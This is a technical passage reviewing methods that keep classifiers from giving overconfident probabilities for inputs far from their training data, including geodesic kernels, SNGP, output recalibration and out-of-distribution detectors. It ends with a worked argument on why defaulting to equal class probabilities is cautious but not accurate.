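Dey, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels*, change what a trained forest or ReLU network does within each of its regions. They keep the regions that contain training inputs and fit a normal density to the inputs in each one. For a new input, they use only the density of the nearest region. Nearness in a forest depends on how many trees put two inputs in the same leaf, and in a network it depends on how many paths through the units the two inputs activate in the same way.

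A reading of 100 may therefore use the same region as a reading of 9, but the density fitted there is almost zero at 100. As the earlier discussion of kernel density estimates showed, almost-zero densities can still have an extreme ratio. To prevent this, the method adds a small constant to the density of each class:

P(class | x) = share(class) × [density(x | class) + constant] ÷ (sum of the same product over all classes)

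If the ill and the healthy are equally common and have densities of 0.04 and 0.02 at some point, adding a constant of 0.001 to each density lowers the probability of illness from 0.667 to 0.661. If both densities are a thousand times smaller, adding the same constant lowers the probability from 0.667 to 0.505. The output provably tends to the class shares as the distance from the training data grows.

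Both versions were tested on 45 tabular datasets, with test points placed on spheres up to five times as far out as the farthest training input. At these distant points, both gave probabilities much closer to the class shares than the original forests and networks did, and their accuracy on ordinary data was similar or better. Conventional recalibration methods improved calibration in the bulk but failed on the distant points.

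For images, Dey and colleagues applied the method to the last layers of a pretrained network. For the version trained on CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and the largest class share fell from 0.47 to 0.12 on CIFAR-100 images and from 0.87 to 0.01 on house numbers. Accuracy fell from 98.1% to 97.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.7% to 85.5% on CIFAR-100, where the ECE improved from 0.10 to 0.02. In these experiments, the guarantee is based on distances between the network's features, so it does not cover an unusual image whose features are close to those of the training images. The method also has to store a density for every region that contains training data, which is a problem for very large datasets.

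Dey and colleagues argue for class shares by setting the class densities equal outside the data, because there is no evidence there for any class. This step is questionable, since a lack of evidence about two densities doesn't make them equal. In the example of two normal classes with equal spread, the ratio of the densities grows without limit. The score Dey and colleagues use for distant inputs treats the class shares as the correct answer, so it measures only whether the output meets the ignorance standard.

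### Distance-aware networks

SNGP, which Jeremiah Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, puts a Gaussian process on top of a network's features and restricts the earlier layers so that inputs far from each other have features far from each other. Each restricted layer adds a correction to its input. If the corrections for two inputs differ by at most half the distance between the inputs, the layer's outputs are at least half as far apart as its inputs. Ten such layers therefore preserve at least 0.5^10, or about a thousandth, of the original distance.

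An input far enough from the data must therefore also be far from it in the feature space. There, an exact Gaussian process with a radial-basis kernel and a prior mean of zero returns to equal class probabilities. Practical versions approximate the Gaussian process, so this holds only approximately for them. The guarantee can also be weak at moderate distances, since an input 1,000 units from the data might have features only one unit away.

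The restriction has a drawback in the bulk, where it keeps the network from fully discarding differences that are irrelevant to the class, such as the colour of the background. Dey and colleagues report that a 2023 version captured uncertainty better than conventional approaches.

### Recalibrating from the output

Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *A probability calibrator for machine-learning classifiers*, treat a classifier's output like the result of a medical test. They collect outputs for labelled cases that the classifier didn't train on, estimate how often each combination of output and class occurs, and calculate the probability of the class given the output. They assume nothing about the shape of this relationship except that it is fairly smooth.

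They tested the method on a drug-discovery problem in which 9% of the molecules were active. A random forest's output of 0.5 corresponded to a 75% probability of activity, and an output of 1 to 92%. For a neural network with two output scores, the calibrated probability came close to its extremes only in narrow ranges of the scores. Elsewhere it returned to 50%, with very wide uncertainty, while the softmax went to extreme values. The 50% comes from the method's prior assumptions, whereas the share of active molecules in the data would have given 9%.

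The calibrator receives only the classifier's output, so it can't distinguish inputs that produce the same output. A random forest, for example, gives the same output everywhere beyond its last threshold, and so does any calibrator based on it. A ReLU network's scores become unusual far enough from the data, so the calibrator can react. Dyrland and colleagues stress that the labelled cases must be representative of future ones, so there is no guarantee for inputs from a different source.

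In the experiment, calibration required a fifth of the data, though the same cases can also serve as the test set. The calculation takes hours, but developers need to do it only once.

### Abstaining when a detector fires

A developer can instead use a separate detector to decide whether the classifier should answer. This leaves the probabilities for accepted inputs unchanged and tells the user why there is no answer for the others. With an output of 0.5, the user can't tell whether data are missing and may also take the wrong action. For example, if the classifier gives unreadable records a probability of 0.5, a doctor who treats everyone with a probability above 0.4 would treat every patient whose record is unreadable.

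The density mixture and the extra class each already contain a detector. The mixture calculates P(outside | x) and then blends it into the class probability. A developer could instead report the two numbers separately, such as 0.99 and "100 times more likely to be from outside". This preserves more information than the blended 0.505, from which neither can be recovered.

For a single feature, a detector can be as simple as a range check. The clinic would flag any reading outside −10 to 10. False alarms become more common as features are added. A new value of a continuous feature lies outside the range of N earlier values with probability 2 ÷ (N + 1). With 10,000 training records and 588 independent features, about 11% of ordinary new records would have at least one value out of range. Real features are often correlated, which lowers this figure. A range check also misses unusual combinations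 of ordinary values, such as an adult who is 190 cm tall and weighs 40 kg.

More elaborate detectors use the network's features. Rashid and colleagues tested one called DDU, which fits a mixture of normal densities to the last layer of a trained network. It rejected all the magnified noise. But at a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, it also accepted 38% of foreign images for CIFAR-10 and 66% for CIFAR-100. For handwritten digits it accepted 48%, far more than the 11% accepted by a detector based on the standard network's confidence.

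Meinke and Hein found a similar weakness in a detector based on the distance to each class in feature space. It separated uniform noise from CIFAR-10 images perfectly, but when they searched near the noise images, they always found an image it failed to detect. It was also slightly worse than the network's own confidence at detecting CIFAR-100 images. A separate detector therefore works well for magnified or corrupted inputs, where even a simple one is enough, but it often misses unfamiliar photographs.

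### Why caution is not accuracy

Nearly all of these methods replace the extrapolated probability with a default, usually an equal probability for each class. This default is wrong wherever the true probability is near 0 or 1, as it is in the far tail of the gamma-distributed data.

Limiting confidence far from the data can be reasonable when nobody knows how the classes behave there. If a classifier gives 0.999 for a distant input and that probability is correct, replacing it with 0.5 increases the expected log loss by 0.69. If the true probability is 0.5, the replacement reduces the expected log loss by 2.76. The replacement is therefore better on average unless 0.999 has at least an 80% chance of being correct. That threshold rises to 90% if the alternative is a true probability of 0.001, meaning that the other class is almost certain. This calculation justifies caution, but it isn't evidence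 that the true probability is near 0.5.

Accuracy requires either data from the region or a justified assumption about it. Even a modest assumption can help. Suppose medical knowledge implies that a higher reading never lowers the probability of illness. Since the true probability at a reading of 10 is 0.67, it must be at least 0.67 at 100. An output of 0.5 is therefore wrong by at least 0.17, which is the largest possible error for an output of 0.83.

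Knowing how strange inputs arise can help even more. Perhaps nearly all readings of 100 in the clinic's records are readings of 10.0 entered without the decimal point. Two in three of these patients are ill, so the true conditional probability at a recorded reading of 100 is about 0.67, rather than the clinic's 0.999 or the default of 0.5. The clinic could check this explanation against the original laboratory reports without finding out which patients are ill.

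If there is no such knowledge, the clinic needs labelled cases. A few can rule out a bad default. If ten genuine patients with readings near 100 are all ill, a true probability of 0.5 is very implausible, because it would produce that result only once in 1,024 times. Confirming near-certainty takes many more cases. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of such patients are ill, the clinic would need 299 of them, all ill. For readings near 1,000, it would have to collect new cases or assume that the pattern continues.
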